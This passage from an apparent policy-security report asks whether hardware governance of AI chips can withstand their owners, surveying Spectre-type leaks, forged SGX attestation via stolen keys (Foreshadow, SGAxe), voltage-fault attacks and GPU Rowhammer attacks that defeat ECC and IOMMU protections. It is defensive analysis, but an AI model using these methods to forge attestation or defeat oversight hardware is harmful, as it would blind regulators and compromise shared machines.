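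Intel released a microcode update, and its *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) states that the update's effect on standard benchmarks is within the normal variation between runs. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% from the update, and between 1.6% and 8.3% from software alternatives. The two accounts are compatible if the slowdown depends heavily on the workload. These figures cover only one fix, and a server needs many at the same time.

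VMScape, an attack that a team at ETH Zurich published in September 2025, lets a cloud customer's virtual machine read data from the host. The predictors on all of AMD's Zen processors, up to and including Zen 5, cannot distinguish the host's activity from a guest's, according to the team's summary (reproduced in Openwall, 2025). Intel's Coffee Lake processors have related weaknesses. On an AMD Zen 4 machine, the attack read 32 bytes per second, including disk-encryption keys, from the host program that emulates the virtual machine's hardware, according to the paper's abstract in Semiconductor Engineering. The full attack took less than 13 minutes and succeeded 43% of the time, according to SC Media.

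AMD and Intel issued advisories, and Linux developers released a fix. The researchers found that clearing the predictor at selected moments would stop VMScape with little effect on performance in common cases. Intel (2025) considered its existing mitigations sufficient and worked with Linux developers to apply them to the affected host software.

TONTOU, the attack on saferet, exploits the time that always passes between cleaning or isolating a processor's predictor and using the next prediction. Many defences share this gap, which is only two instructions long in saferet. Trujillo and Yan used interrupts, the brief pauses in which a processor deals with a timer or a device, to contaminate the predictor again during the gap. On AMD's Zen 2, they read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy. They found the file that holds the system's password hashes in 5 of 10 attempts,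 each taking about 18 minutes.

The researchers also caused wrong predictions on Intel processors, but did not build a complete attack there. MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that nominally the same Intel hardware protection worked on one processor generation and failed on another. Cleaning the predictor a second time, after the interrupt, looks workable on AMD's processors, but on Intel's it could make the attack more reliable. Blocking interrupts during the gap would probably slow the machine too much.

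The vendors responded differently. AMD worked with Linux developers on a patch, which users get by updating their operating system. Intel's *TONTOU* (2026) links the behaviour to earlier attacks that the company's guidance already covers, and Intel does not plan to add to that guidance. Arm, whose processors Trujillo and Yan did not test, told them that it does not actively protect against this kind of leak.

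*Branch Target Reuse* (2026), by the security group VUSec, shows that branch predictions can outlast the code they were made for in software that generates and replaces code as it runs. VUSec's attack on the Linux kernel read 8 bytes per second on modern Intel processors. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that processors from all three companies are affected. The hardware vendors told VUSec that software should provide the fix, and the Linux developers and Oracle have since deployed mitigations.

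SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major variants of Spectre worked on three commercial processor designs based on RISC-V, an open standard that any company can use. On one of them, the researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Defences from other processors do not carry over directly. A designer who chooses RISC-V for a security component therefore can't assume that it avoids Spectre, at least if the processor runs instructions out of order, as these three do.

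### What the attacks can reach

These rates are slow for copying large amounts of data but fast enough for keys. A 32-byte key would take about 6 milliseconds to read at the highest rate reported for Branch Privilege Injection, and about 6 seconds at TONTOU's rate. These times exclude finding the key and correcting errors, which can take much longer. A gigabyte would take two days at the first rate and almost six years at the second, so nobody is likely to steal a large model's weights this way.

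Intel said in May 2025 that it knew of no real-world exploits of transient-execution vulnerabilities. This is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers but less so for a regulator, because companies usually learn of attacks from their victims, and an owner who attacks their own machine has no reason to report it.

The data read in these demonstrations would not help such an owner much, since an administrator can already read it. The results matter for governance because they show how often boundaries between two parties on the same processor have failed, sometimes after several rounds of repairs. Researchers have used related attacks to extract attestation keys from TEEs, which are supposed to protect data from the owner as well.

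Transient-execution attacks can read data but not alter it, because the processor discards whatever the transient instructions would have written. A chip's owner could not use Spectre to lower a usage counter or change the chip's firmware, except by stealing a key that authorises the change.

The secret also has to pass through hardware that shares state with the attacker's code, such as a cache or a predictor. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues call a related condition "secret reachability" and identify it as a requirement common to all Spectre v2 attacks. If a key stays in a separate security processor with its own memory, caches and predictors, a program on the host CPU has no shared state through which to read it. All of the findings above concern CPUs and don't show whether GPUs speculate in a comparable way.

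It can be hard to tell from outside what a processor's components share. *SKYFALL*, a 2026 attack on AMD processors, recovered decrypted microcode from data left in the CPU's cache. The attack requires the kind of privileged access an owner has.

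## Have software-only attacks defeated trusted execution and attestation?

Software-only attacks have defeated both trusted execution and attestation, at least on CPUs. Researchers have used them to extract the keys that Intel processors use for remote attestation, and have then signed false reports that passed as genuine. These attacks defeated Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which is the nearest precedent for chip-level governance because Intel meant it to protect data even from whoever controls the machine.

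The security engineering blog Unmitigated Risk lists copy protection on desktop computers among the main early uses of SGX, which arrived in 2015. A film studio wants a customer's computer to play a disc without revealing the keys that decrypt it, so the studio's adversary is the computer's owner. A regulator of AI compute would be in much the same position with respect to the owners of AI chips.

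### Foreshadow and SGAxe

SGX keeps sensitive code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that even the operating system should be unable to read. For attestation, Intel supplies a quoting enclave that signs each report with the machine's private attestation key.

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, copied that key with a transient-execution attack that could read the entire memory of any enclave, including Intel's own. They then used the key to convince a remote party that a genuine enclave was running their code, when the code was running outside SGX under their full control. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all its Core processors with SGX, but not its low-power Atom line.

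Careful programming would not have protected enclaves from Foreshadow. Earlier Spectre-type attacks on SGX needed a suitable weakness in the enclave's code, but Foreshadow worked on enclaves without one, and even on enclaves that weren't running. According to the same team's follow-up article (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019, *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*), an ordinary program could carry out the basic attack, and administrator rights made it more reliable.

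The researchers also extracted sealing keys, which enclaves use to protect data they store on disk. With these keys, they could read the stored data, change it and reseal it, and SGX could not detect the change. So an attack that could only read memory also let them alter stored data. They could have changed a usage counter stored this way just as easily.

Two teams found Foreshadow independently and reported it to Intel within three weeks of each other in January 2018, so a well-funded evader might find such a flaw too. Van Bulck and colleagues say that the attack leaves no trace in typical log files and that an attacker with administrator rights could probably edit the logs anyway.

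The existing fixes for Spectre and Meltdown did not stop Foreshadow, so Intel released new microcode, and operating systems and hypervisors needed updates too. Intel also revoked the stolen keys. Two years later, *CacheOut* (Van Schaik, Minkin and colleagues, 2020) described an attack called SGAxe that again extracted attestation keys, this time from a machine that had every available update and that Intel considered trustworthy. The researchers signed a false report, and Intel's attestation service accepted it. They set up a Twitter bot that signed reports for anyone who asked, including people without an SGX machine.

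Some processors released after 2018 had partial protection against SGAxe. For the rest, Intel planned to release new microcode and replace all earlier attestation keys. Van Schaik and colleagues knew of no malicious use of SGAxe, but the attack, like Foreshadow, would have been very hard to detect.

### Why one stolen key can undermine many reports

An attacker who copies an attestation key can keep producing false reports about any software they like without attacking the machine again, whereas the damage from a stolen password or document is mostly limited to what that secret protects.

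Intel's signature scheme made a leaked attestation key more damaging. Early SGX attestation used group signatures, in which each machine has its own private key but a single public key verifies signatures from the whole group. The verifier learns that a member of the group signed the report, but not which one. Intel chose this scheme for privacy, so that services couldn't identify individual computers. As Van Bulck and colleagues point out, it also let an attacker with one leaked key pass off any number of fake machines as genuine. Intel could revoke the key once it learned of the theft, but it would have little evidence if the thief kept it secret.

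A regulator would probably not want this kind of anonymity, since it needs to know which chip sent each report. On the H100, the certificate ties each key to a particular chip, so a thief could use a stolen key to impersonate only that chip. If the same chip seemed to be in two places at once, the regulator could investigate and revoke its certificate. This limits the damage from a single theft, but not from a software attack that the owner can repeat on every chip in a data centre. If the owner also kept the false reports consistent, the regulator would have few contradictions to find.

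### Revoking keys and restoring trust

Intel calls its repair process Trusted Computing Base recovery. The company releases a fix, usually as microcode that the machine's manufacturer includes in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. After the owner installs the update, the processor gets new attestation keys that reflect the new version. Verifiers can then reject reports from machines still running the old version. Intel describes a similar process for its management engine, a separate controller, in which a firmware update moves the machine to a new signing group and requires a new key.

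*How Stuff Gets eXposed*, a 2022 study of SGX in practice, found that manufacturers took almost two months on average to release BIOS updates for six well-known vulnerabilities. Some products got the fix before the flaw became public, while others got it only after several months or never.

The study's example of a slow response is Secret Network, a blockchain that hid transactions by keeping the same master key in an enclave on every participating machine. Researchers bought an inexpensive PC with a flaw that had been public since August 2022. The PC passed the network's attestation check, so they could join and extract the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Intel first planned to complete its recovery in March 2023, seven months after the flaw was disclosed, then moved the date up to November 2022. In the meantime, the network's developers stopped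 accepting new machines. They estimated that 4% of those already registered were potentially vulnerable.

The maker of PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted machines without the latest fixes because it couldn't expect film viewers to install BIOS updates. Four years after the Foreshadow attack became public, the researchers used it to extract attestation keys from an unpatched computer and signed their own reports with them. The company's server accepted their software as a genuine enclave and sent it the keys for decrypting discs.

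A regulator could be stricter than a software company, but it would face the same trade-off. Intel allows a grace period because rejecting unpatched machines immediately could cut off a large share of a service's users. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, a verifier can require new fixes as soon as Intel discloses the flaws, but the default settings do not require them for another 12 months. Intel disclosed flaws in its newer TEE in February 2026, so a verifier that uses the defaults may accept a machine without those fixes until February 2027. Some updates can take effect while the machine is running, but others need a new BIOS and a restart, which would interrupt a training run.

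Replacing keys also depends on the safety of the secrets from which the processor derives them. In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip, by running his own microcode. As Unmitigated Risk explains, that key protects others that Intel fixed permanently in the hardware, so no update can change them. Nobody has demonstrated such an extraction on current server processors.

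### Faults from voltage and frequency

Foreshadow and SGAxe read secrets, while another group of attacks makes the processor calculate incorrectly. A processor needs enough voltage for its speed, because otherwise signals may arrive too late and produce a wrong result. To save power, many chips let the operating system adjust both voltage and speed. These controls were mostly designed without security in mind, and the chip's owner normally has access to them.

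*CLKscrew* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used software controls for processor frequency and voltage to attack TrustZone, Arm's TEE, on a Nexus 6 phone. The attack extracted a secret encryption key and got TrustZone to load code that the researchers had signed themselves. The second result matters more for governance because secure boot and offline licences also depend on a signature check, and CLKscrew defeated one without any equipment. The paper attributes the problem to the basic design of power management, not to a hardware or software bug. The vendors reproduced the fault within three weeks of hearing about it and began working on protections. Another team later showed that voltage changes alone could also cause faults in TrustZone.

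Plundervolt, which became public in December 2019, brought this kind of attack to SGX. SGX encrypts its memory and checks it for tampering, so Rowhammer attacks on it had only halted the machine. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) instead caused errors inside the processor, where the memory check could not catch them. These errors changed the results of multiplications and encryption steps, which allowed the attackers to recover complete RSA and AES keys from test programs running in enclaves. In another test, the attack made an enclave write secret data into unprotected memory, although the enclave's code contained no mistakes.

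They also corrupted reports that one enclave uses to identify itself to another on the same machine. The corruption made attestation fail but did not produce a false report that anyone would accept. They left open whether these errors might reveal something about the processor's long-term keys.

Intel's fix suits cases where the owner is the adversary. According to Intel, a BIOS update locks the voltage at its default setting, and remote attestation shows whether the lock is on. The processor's attestation keys also depend on whether the voltage control was disabled at start-up, so an owner who turns it back on can't keep using the locked state's keys. But Murdock and colleagues called the fix ad hoc, because other power or clock controls might allow similar faults. Intel knew of no real-world use of the attack, though two other teams had been investigating the same weakness at about the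 same time.

Little published work tests software-only fault attacks on GPUs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes the first such attack, called "overdrive", and a later version that made an image-recognition model misclassify its inputs. In *Lightning* (2021), Qiu, Sun and colleagues used the driver's voltage and frequency controls to cause faults in three commodity NVIDIA GPUs. Random faults lowered the accuracy of four models by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points on a consumer card. Faults aimed at the most sensitive calculations lowered accuracy by 64.5% on average, and 67.9% of attempts to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded.

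An owner has little reason to damage their own model, so these results would matter to a regulator mainly if similar faults could affect a signature check or a signing key on the accelerator. Qiu and colleagues suggested that their method might threaten encryption, but did not demonstrate this.

The attack is likely to fail on some chips. The 2024 survey reports that some vendors have disabled all software access to these controls. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of energy-based attacks on TEEs, adds that some chips don't give the operating system direct control of voltage and frequency, that precise timing is often impossible, and that differences between devices can make the attack impractical.

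### AMD SEV and Intel TDX, 2023 to 2026

Cloud companies now mostly use TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), and its current form, SEV-SNP, is also meant to stop the host from altering the virtual machine's memory. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). These TEEs matter for governance because the logging software for workload attestation would run inside one.

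Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against alteration. StackWarp, published in January 2026, lets a hostile host change a value that controls how a protected program runs. It affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, including recent server chips. In February 2025, Google reported that AMD's processors used an insecure hash when checking the signature on new microcode, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP.

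TDXdown (2024) let the host run an Intel protected virtual machine one step at a time and count its instructions, which can reveal secrets. Intel's guidance lists a flaw of this kind in its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and lists the later Xeon 6 processors as unaffected. The fix is an update to the TDX module, the software that manages protected virtual machines.

TDXRay, from 2026, let researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstruct word for word what users had typed to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. The attack relied on the host seeing which parts of memory the software used, and didn't need to break the encryption. Developers could prevent this leak by rewriting the software so that the parts of memory it uses don't depend on the text, but they would need to do this for every program that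 handles sensitive data.

As Unmitigated Risk describes them, none of these attacks extracted a machine's attestation key, but an owner might not need it. If an attack such as CacheWarp or StackWarp let the owner alter the logging software after launch, the machine could still send a genuine, validly signed report even though the log was false. No published result applies these attacks to governance software, but they target the property such software would rely on.

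TEE.fail (2025) extracted attestation keys that both SGX and TDX rely on, using a device costing about $1,000 that monitors the connection between processor and memory. The attack needs physical access to the machine, so it tests the hardware's protection against physical tampering, not against software attacks.

Many other flaws never lead to well-known attacks. Intel's guidance covers 24 security advisories from February 2024 to February 2026 for flaws that affected SGX or TDX. Some of these advisories concern ordinary programming errors, and no single processor had all of the flaws.

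### Would a separate security processor have been safer?

Designers of governance hardware can reply that the attacked chips were general-purpose CPUs running secret and hostile code side by side. Dark Reading's *Foreshadow, SGX & the Failure of Trusted Execution* identifies this sharing as the reason speculative-execution attacks worked on SGX. A governance chip could keep its keys in a separate processor that runs only the manufacturer's firmware. Apple's phones have done this since 2013, with a dedicated processor and encrypted memory for fingerprints and keys. Unmitigated Risk reports that even someone with full control of the phone's main processor could not reach that memory.

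A separate processor is a good defense against Foreshadow and SGAxe, which read data from caches and buffers that enclaves share with other programs. But it would not protect proposals that keep their logging software on the host CPU, because those would use the same TEEs that researchers have been attacking.

Giving the secret code its own core may not protect it. The CrossTalk attack, published alongside SGAxe, read data from a buffer that all the cores on an Intel processor share. The data included random numbers that SGX uses in its cryptography.

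Unmitigated Risk argues that SGX failed largely because companies moved a desktop technology into the cloud, where strangers share the same hardware. This explains why the attacks became a serious problem for cloud customers, but not why SGX failed in the case of PowerDVD, where researchers had the computer to themselves and defeated the kind of copy protection that SGX was originally built for. A data centre that runs only its owner's software would likewise be no safer from the owner.

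The microcode flaw that Google found arose because AMD's processors checked signatures with an unsuitable hash. It did not depend on shared hardware, so a separate security processor could have the same flaw.

Voltage attacks don't depend on shared caches either. TrustZone and SGX separate protected programs from ordinary ones, but both kinds of program run on circuits that share a power supply. Smartcard makers have spent decades defending much simpler chips against voltage faults. Murdock and colleagues describe one design in which two identical processors run the same code and constantly compare results, but consider it too expensive for a whole consumer CPU. A small security processor would cost much less to duplicate. Without such protection, its safety would depend partly on whether the owner's software can change its voltage or clock speed.

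## Does Rowhammer work on the memory of AI accelerators?

Rowhammer works on the GDDR6 memory of several NVIDIA workstation cards, and on one of them it has worked even with error correction turned on. Most data-centre AI chips use HBM instead, and nobody has published a successful Rowhammer attack on the HBM inside an accelerator.

A program can carry out a Rowhammer attack just by reading its own memory very quickly, without the access to the chip's power controls that a voltage attack needs. The attack can alter data that the program isn't permitted to change, such as a page table, another program's code or a model's weights. Whether it could also alter a usage counter or a licence depends on where the designer stores them.

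### How reading one row can change another

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, called a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh its cells regularly by reading them and restoring their charge. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a refresh about every 22 milliseconds in GDDR6.

The cells sit in rows, and the memory must activate a whole row to read any cell in it. Each activation slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows, making their cells lose charge a little faster. In normal use, the next refresh restores the charge before any value is lost. But if a program activates one row thousands of times between refreshes, a cell in a nearby row can lose so much charge that the memory reads it as the opposite value. The next refresh then writes the wrong value back, and the error stays until something overwrites it.

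The number of activations this takes has fallen as manufacturers have made cells smaller and packed them more tightly. Hu, Brown and colleagues cite minimums in *GDDRHammer* of about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. The lowest figure in the GPUHammer tests, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, was 12,300. In theory, a program could make about 500,000 activations between refreshes in each of that card's banks, which are sections of memory that work independently. The card's rows would therefore be easy to disturb without some further defence.

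The usual defence, which manufacturers introduced with DDR4, is Target Row Refresh. A circuit inside the memory looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. However, the circuit can track only a limited number of rows and doesn't check every activation, so it can miss a row that an attacker is hammering. Manufacturers keep the details secret, so outsiders have to find out how well it protects a given chip by trying to flip bits.

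Weak cells are in different places even on cards of the same model, but on any one card the same cells tend to flip again. An attacker therefore starts by searching for them. A cloud customer may have only a few hours for this, while an owner can take months.

### The record on CPUs

Researchers first publicly reported Rowhammer in 2014, on DDR3 memory. A year later, a Google team used it to gain the privileges of the operating system's kernel. Others have since caused bit flips from JavaScript on a web page, over a network and on phones.

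In 2020, an attack called TRRespass bypassed Target Row Refresh, DDR4's defense against Rowhammer, on roughly 30% of modern DDR4 modules, according to Hu and colleagues. Memory makers had claimed that DDR4 solved the problem. In 2022, the Blacksmith attack caused as many as 550,000 bit flips per gigabyte.

Rowhammer attacks have also defeated error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair errors. Researchers did this on DDR3 in 2019, and an attack called ECC.fail did it on DDR4 servers in 2025. DDR5 adds error correction inside each memory chip (on-die ECC), but Phoenix (2026) succeeded against DDR5 with this protection on. The DDR5 standard also defines a command that gives the memory extra time for protective refreshes, but Hu and colleagues report that CPUs with DDR5 don't use it.

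Rowhammer can also expose secrets. How often a cell flips depends partly on the data around it, and an attack called RAMBleed used this to infer bits that the attacker could not read. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect on the A6000 and suggested that RAMBleed might work on GPUs, but they didn't try it.

### GPUHammer and the first flips on a GPU

GPUs looked like harder targets than CPUs. GPU memory takes about four times as long to respond, which limits how fast a program can activate rows, and it refreshes more often. NVIDIA also doesn't disclose how memory addresses map to rows.

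GPUHammer, a paper from the University of Toronto, tested four memory banks on each of three cards for about 30 hours per bank. The cards were an A6000, a laptop RTX 3080, and an A100, which is a data-centre accelerator with HBM2e memory. The A6000, tested with ECC off, had eight bit flips, with at least one in each of the four banks. The other two cards had none.

Eight flips were enough to ruin an image-recognition model in a test where the attacker and the victim took turns on the same card. A single flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. Across five models, average accuracy fell from 71.26% to 0.08%.

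The damage is so large because the models stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, in which some bits form an exponent that sets the number's size. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and one such weight can dominate the rest of the calculation. Two of the four flips that Lin and colleagues tried hit this bit. The other two hit less important bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

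As with voltage faults, an owner gains nothing by ruining their own model, but the result matters for governance because it showed that a program could change protected data on a discrete GPU at all.

NVIDIA responded with a security notice on 9 July 2025. In it, NVIDIA acknowledged a successful attack on an A6000 without system-level ECC, which is provided by the GPU's memory controller (quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*). NVIDIA advised customers to turn on this protection across product lines from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Hopper and Blackwell cards with on-die ECC use that feature automatically. NVIDIA also warned that the risk "varies based on DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

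The long list of products looks like a precaution. At the time, an attack had been demonstrated only on the A6000, so the list isn't evidence that Hopper or Blackwell chips are vulnerable.

### From GPU memory to the host

GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, three papers presented at a security conference in May 2026, used bit flips to take control of the whole machine. All three targeted the GPU's page tables. Each entry in a page table contains the address of a block of physical memory. If a flip changes that address, a program may gain access to memory that isn't its own, including other page tables. It can then rewrite those tables to reach everything in the GPU's memory.

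A GPU can also read and write the host's memory. The main safeguard is the IOMMU, a unit in the host that restricts which parts of its memory a device can access. GDDRHammer and GeForge reached the host only when the IOMMU was off. That condition is fairly easy to meet, because the IOMMU is off by default in the BIOS, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), and an owner can turn it off if it is on.

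GPUBreach gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the memory where it exchanges data with its driver. Lin and colleagues corrupted data there that the driver trusts, making the driver perform improper writes inside the kernel. NVIDIA could perhaps harden the driver against this last step, but a driver update wouldn't stop the bit flips in GPU memory.

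GPUBreach also changed a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations, while the library was in GPU memory. This reduced the accuracy of models from as much as 80% to zero. For a regulator, the lost accuracy matters less than the change to code that had already loaded, because a measurement taken at launch would still match the expected value.

GDDRHammer provides the best evidence of how common these bit flips are. Hu and colleagues tested 17 RTX A6000s and found flips on 16. On those 16, six hours of testing produced between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte, averaging 1,032. They found none on eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which are from the next generation. Once they had found a suitable flip on an A6000, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials to reach the host's memory.

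The Rowhammer weakness is not limited to one model or to workstation cards. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, found more than 1,100 bit flips on a consumer card, the RTX 3060.

None of the three papers lists the GPU's identity key or its management firmware among the things it reached.

### What ECC repairs and what it misses

Turning on ECC stopped all of the attacks described so far. On cards with GDDR6, however, the check bits take up ordinary memory. With ECC on, the A6000 loses 6.25% of its capacity and up to 12% of its memory bandwidth, and Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning tasks. The card therefore comes with ECC off. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that also left it off by default on their A6000 and A4000 cards.

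NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) infers from tests on an A6000 that one check byte protects each 16-byte block. When the GPU writes a block, its memory controller calculates the check byte from the data. When the GPU reads the block, the controller recalculates the byte and compares it with the stored one. Each bit of data affects the check byte in its own way, so the difference between the two bytes can show which bit is wrong.

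Suppose that a flip in bit A changes the check byte in the pattern 00000111, where each 1 marks a digit that differs. For bit B the pattern is 00011001, for C it is 00110100, and for D it is 00101010. (These patterns are invented for the example.)

- **One flip.** If only A flips, the difference is 00000111. The controller finds that this is A's pattern and flips A back.
- **Two flips.** If A and B both flip, their patterns combine, and any digit that both of them change goes back to its original value. The difference is 00011110. If no single bit has that pattern, the controller can tell that something is wrong but can't repair it.
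- **Three flips.** If A, B and C all flip, the difference is 00101010, which is D's pattern. The controller "repairs" D, although D was correct. The block now has four wrong bits, and the controller records a successful repair.

To alter data unnoticed, an attacker therefore needs three flips in the same 16 bytes. With only a few flips per gigabyte, that would almost never happen.

### GPUThor

GPUThor caused far more flips. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues tested four banks on each of four cards from the Ampere generation, which also includes the A6000 and A100, and found 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The A5000 had the highest rate, close to Blacksmith's record on DDR4. On that card, the attack produced at most about one flip per second.

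The paper compares the five GPU attacks on the A6000, using the earlier papers' own counts:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Works with ECC on? | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | No | Not shown |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | No | With IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | No | With IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | No | With IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Yes | With IOMMU on |

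The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 23,500 times, compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. When the researchers ran both attacks on the same card, the increase ranged from 143 times on the A5000 to 2,602 times on the A6000. With ECC off, GPUThor took about a minute on each of the four cards to get from an ordinary program to control of the host, including the search for a usable flip. With GPUHammer's method, this took almost 22 hours on the A6000.

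The researchers then counted the flips in each 16-byte block and found 387 blocks with two flips and 2 with three across the four cards. ECC would have detected the 387 double flips but not repaired them, and it could have wrongly "repaired" the 2 triple flips. The A5000 had both triple flips and 306 of the double flips. The four cards had about 188,600 flips in total, and ECC would have repaired more than 99% of them, but the remaining fraction of a percent is enough for the attack to work.

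These counts come from runs with ECC off. The A6000 was the only card the researchers could test with ECC on, because their cloud provider did not let them enable it on the other three. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack took control of all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

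On that card, four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, and one silent error that it missed. The researchers used the silent error to take control of the host while both ECC and the IOMMU were on. Finding and preparing usable errors took about four days, and the final stage of the attack took less than two minutes.

One silent error is little evidence to generalise from, but the researchers tested only about 1% of the A6000's 384 banks. An owner who searched the whole card might find many more such errors.

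An attacker can also exploit the detected errors. After such an error, the GPU takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the programs running on it, and a program can still use the corrupted data during that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable places. An attacker could take control of the host this way with the IOMMU off, but Lin and colleagues considered it hard to do in so short a time with the IOMMU on.

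Each detected error also stops all work on the card until someone resets it. With about one error per hour and a typical recovery time of 0.3 hours, a cloud server would be unavailable for around 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, the card reports a fault that entitles its owner to a replacement. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. Lin and colleagues warn that customers could abuse the warranty this way. An owner could presumably also use the fault to give a regulator a plausible explanation for a missing chip.

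### NVIDIA's second notice

The GPUThor team told NVIDIA about the attack in April 2026, and The Next Web dates the company's new security notice to 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which issues security guidance to sites that share computing with researchers, NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer treats it as a complete defence. NVIDIA also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

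According to OSG's summary, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. The paper's results only partly support this. The IOMMU would seriously hinder the attack that uses detected errors, but the silent error gave full control even with the IOMMU on.

Monitoring could also miss an attack. Lin and colleagues point out that a sudden rise in corrected errors could reveal one, but the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The GPU also replaces a faulty row only after it detects an error, so a silent error would not trigger a replacement.

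All of this advice is for owners who want to protect their machines. An owner who wants to defeat a governance mechanism could turn off ECC on a card that allows it, leave the IOMMU off and ignore the error logs. These settings would help a regulator only if the chip enforced them or reported them in a way the owner couldn't fake.

NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more assurance. Many of those products use HBM, and there is much less published evidence on HBM than on GDDR6.

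### What the tests on HBM show

Researchers have used Rowhammer to flip bits in six HBM2 chips, with FPGAs, programmable chips that can send commands directly to the memory. Lin and colleagues cite tests of this kind in which flipping a bit took at least around 20,000 activations, about 60% more than on the A6000. But a program on an accelerator can't control the memory as precisely as an FPGA can, and it also has to get past the accelerator's defences.

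No published test on an accelerator with HBM has found a bit flip. GPUHammer found none in four banks of an A100. GPUThor, a much stronger attack, found none on an A30, an Ampere data-centre card with HBM2.

| Memory | Flips found | No flips found |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere cards | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, most A6000s | A10, laptop RTX 3080, one A6000 |
| GDDR6, Ada cards | None | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 |
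| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 | Six chips in laboratory tests | A30 |
| HBM2e | None | A100 |
| HBM3, HBM3e and GDDR7 | Not tested in these studies | Not tested in these studies |

Hu and colleagues describe the RTX 6000 Ada's memory as GDDR6X, while GPUThor groups it with GDDR6. Neither study found any bit flips on this card.

The last row matters most for AI governance because it includes the H100 and the Blackwell data-centre chips. None of the five GPU papers lists a test on either. They list only NVIDIA cards, so they also provide no evidence about accelerators from AMD or Google.

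GPUThor in its current form probably causes few visible flips on the particular cards where Lin and colleagues found none, compared with tens of thousands per gigabyte on the vulnerable ones. They tested one gigabyte on each card without flips, at every intensity they had developed. If an attack caused an average of three flips per gigabyte, and the flips were independent, the chance of seeing none would be about 5%.

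The A30 may still be vulnerable. In 2025, the best available attack found eight bit flips in four banks of an A6000. A year later, GPUThor found 57,247 in four banks of the same model. Had the A6000 been slightly more resistant, the first study would have found nothing, and the card would have looked as safe as the A100 does now. GPUThor's method was developed on GDDR6, and the paper suggests that the other cards may have different defences that require a more sophisticated attack, or that some may not be vulnerable at all.

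The number of bit flips also varies between cards of the same model. In the GDDRHammer study, one A6000 had none, and among the 16 vulnerable A6000s, the worst had 17 times as many flips per gigabyte as the best. We therefore can't generalize from a few banks on one A100 to every A100.

Error correction may be hiding some flips. GPUHammer (Lin et al.) notes that the A100's memory has on-die ECC, which repairs single flips before a program can see them. The H100 and Blackwell chips have it too. An attack would then have to cause several flips close together, as GPUThor did on the A6000, and a researcher might see no sign of progress until it did.

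Newer HBM may be harder to attack. HBM3 stores 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data, according to Hu and colleagues, which is nearly twice the proportion on the A6000. Its standard also includes a command for extra protective refreshes. But DDR5 has on-die ECC and a similar command, and the Phoenix attack still succeeded against it, partly because processors weren't using the command. Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can respond to a detected error by stopping only the affected program, which limits the disruption but wouldn't prevent an undetected error from altering data.

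Outside researchers will struggle to settle the question. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that no open-source equipment existed for testing GDDR6, HBM2e or HBM3 directly. Researchers therefore have to run programs on finished accelerators, where cells that resist Rowhammer, an effective defence and hidden error correction can all look the same.

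## Do accelerators leak data between programs as CPUs do?

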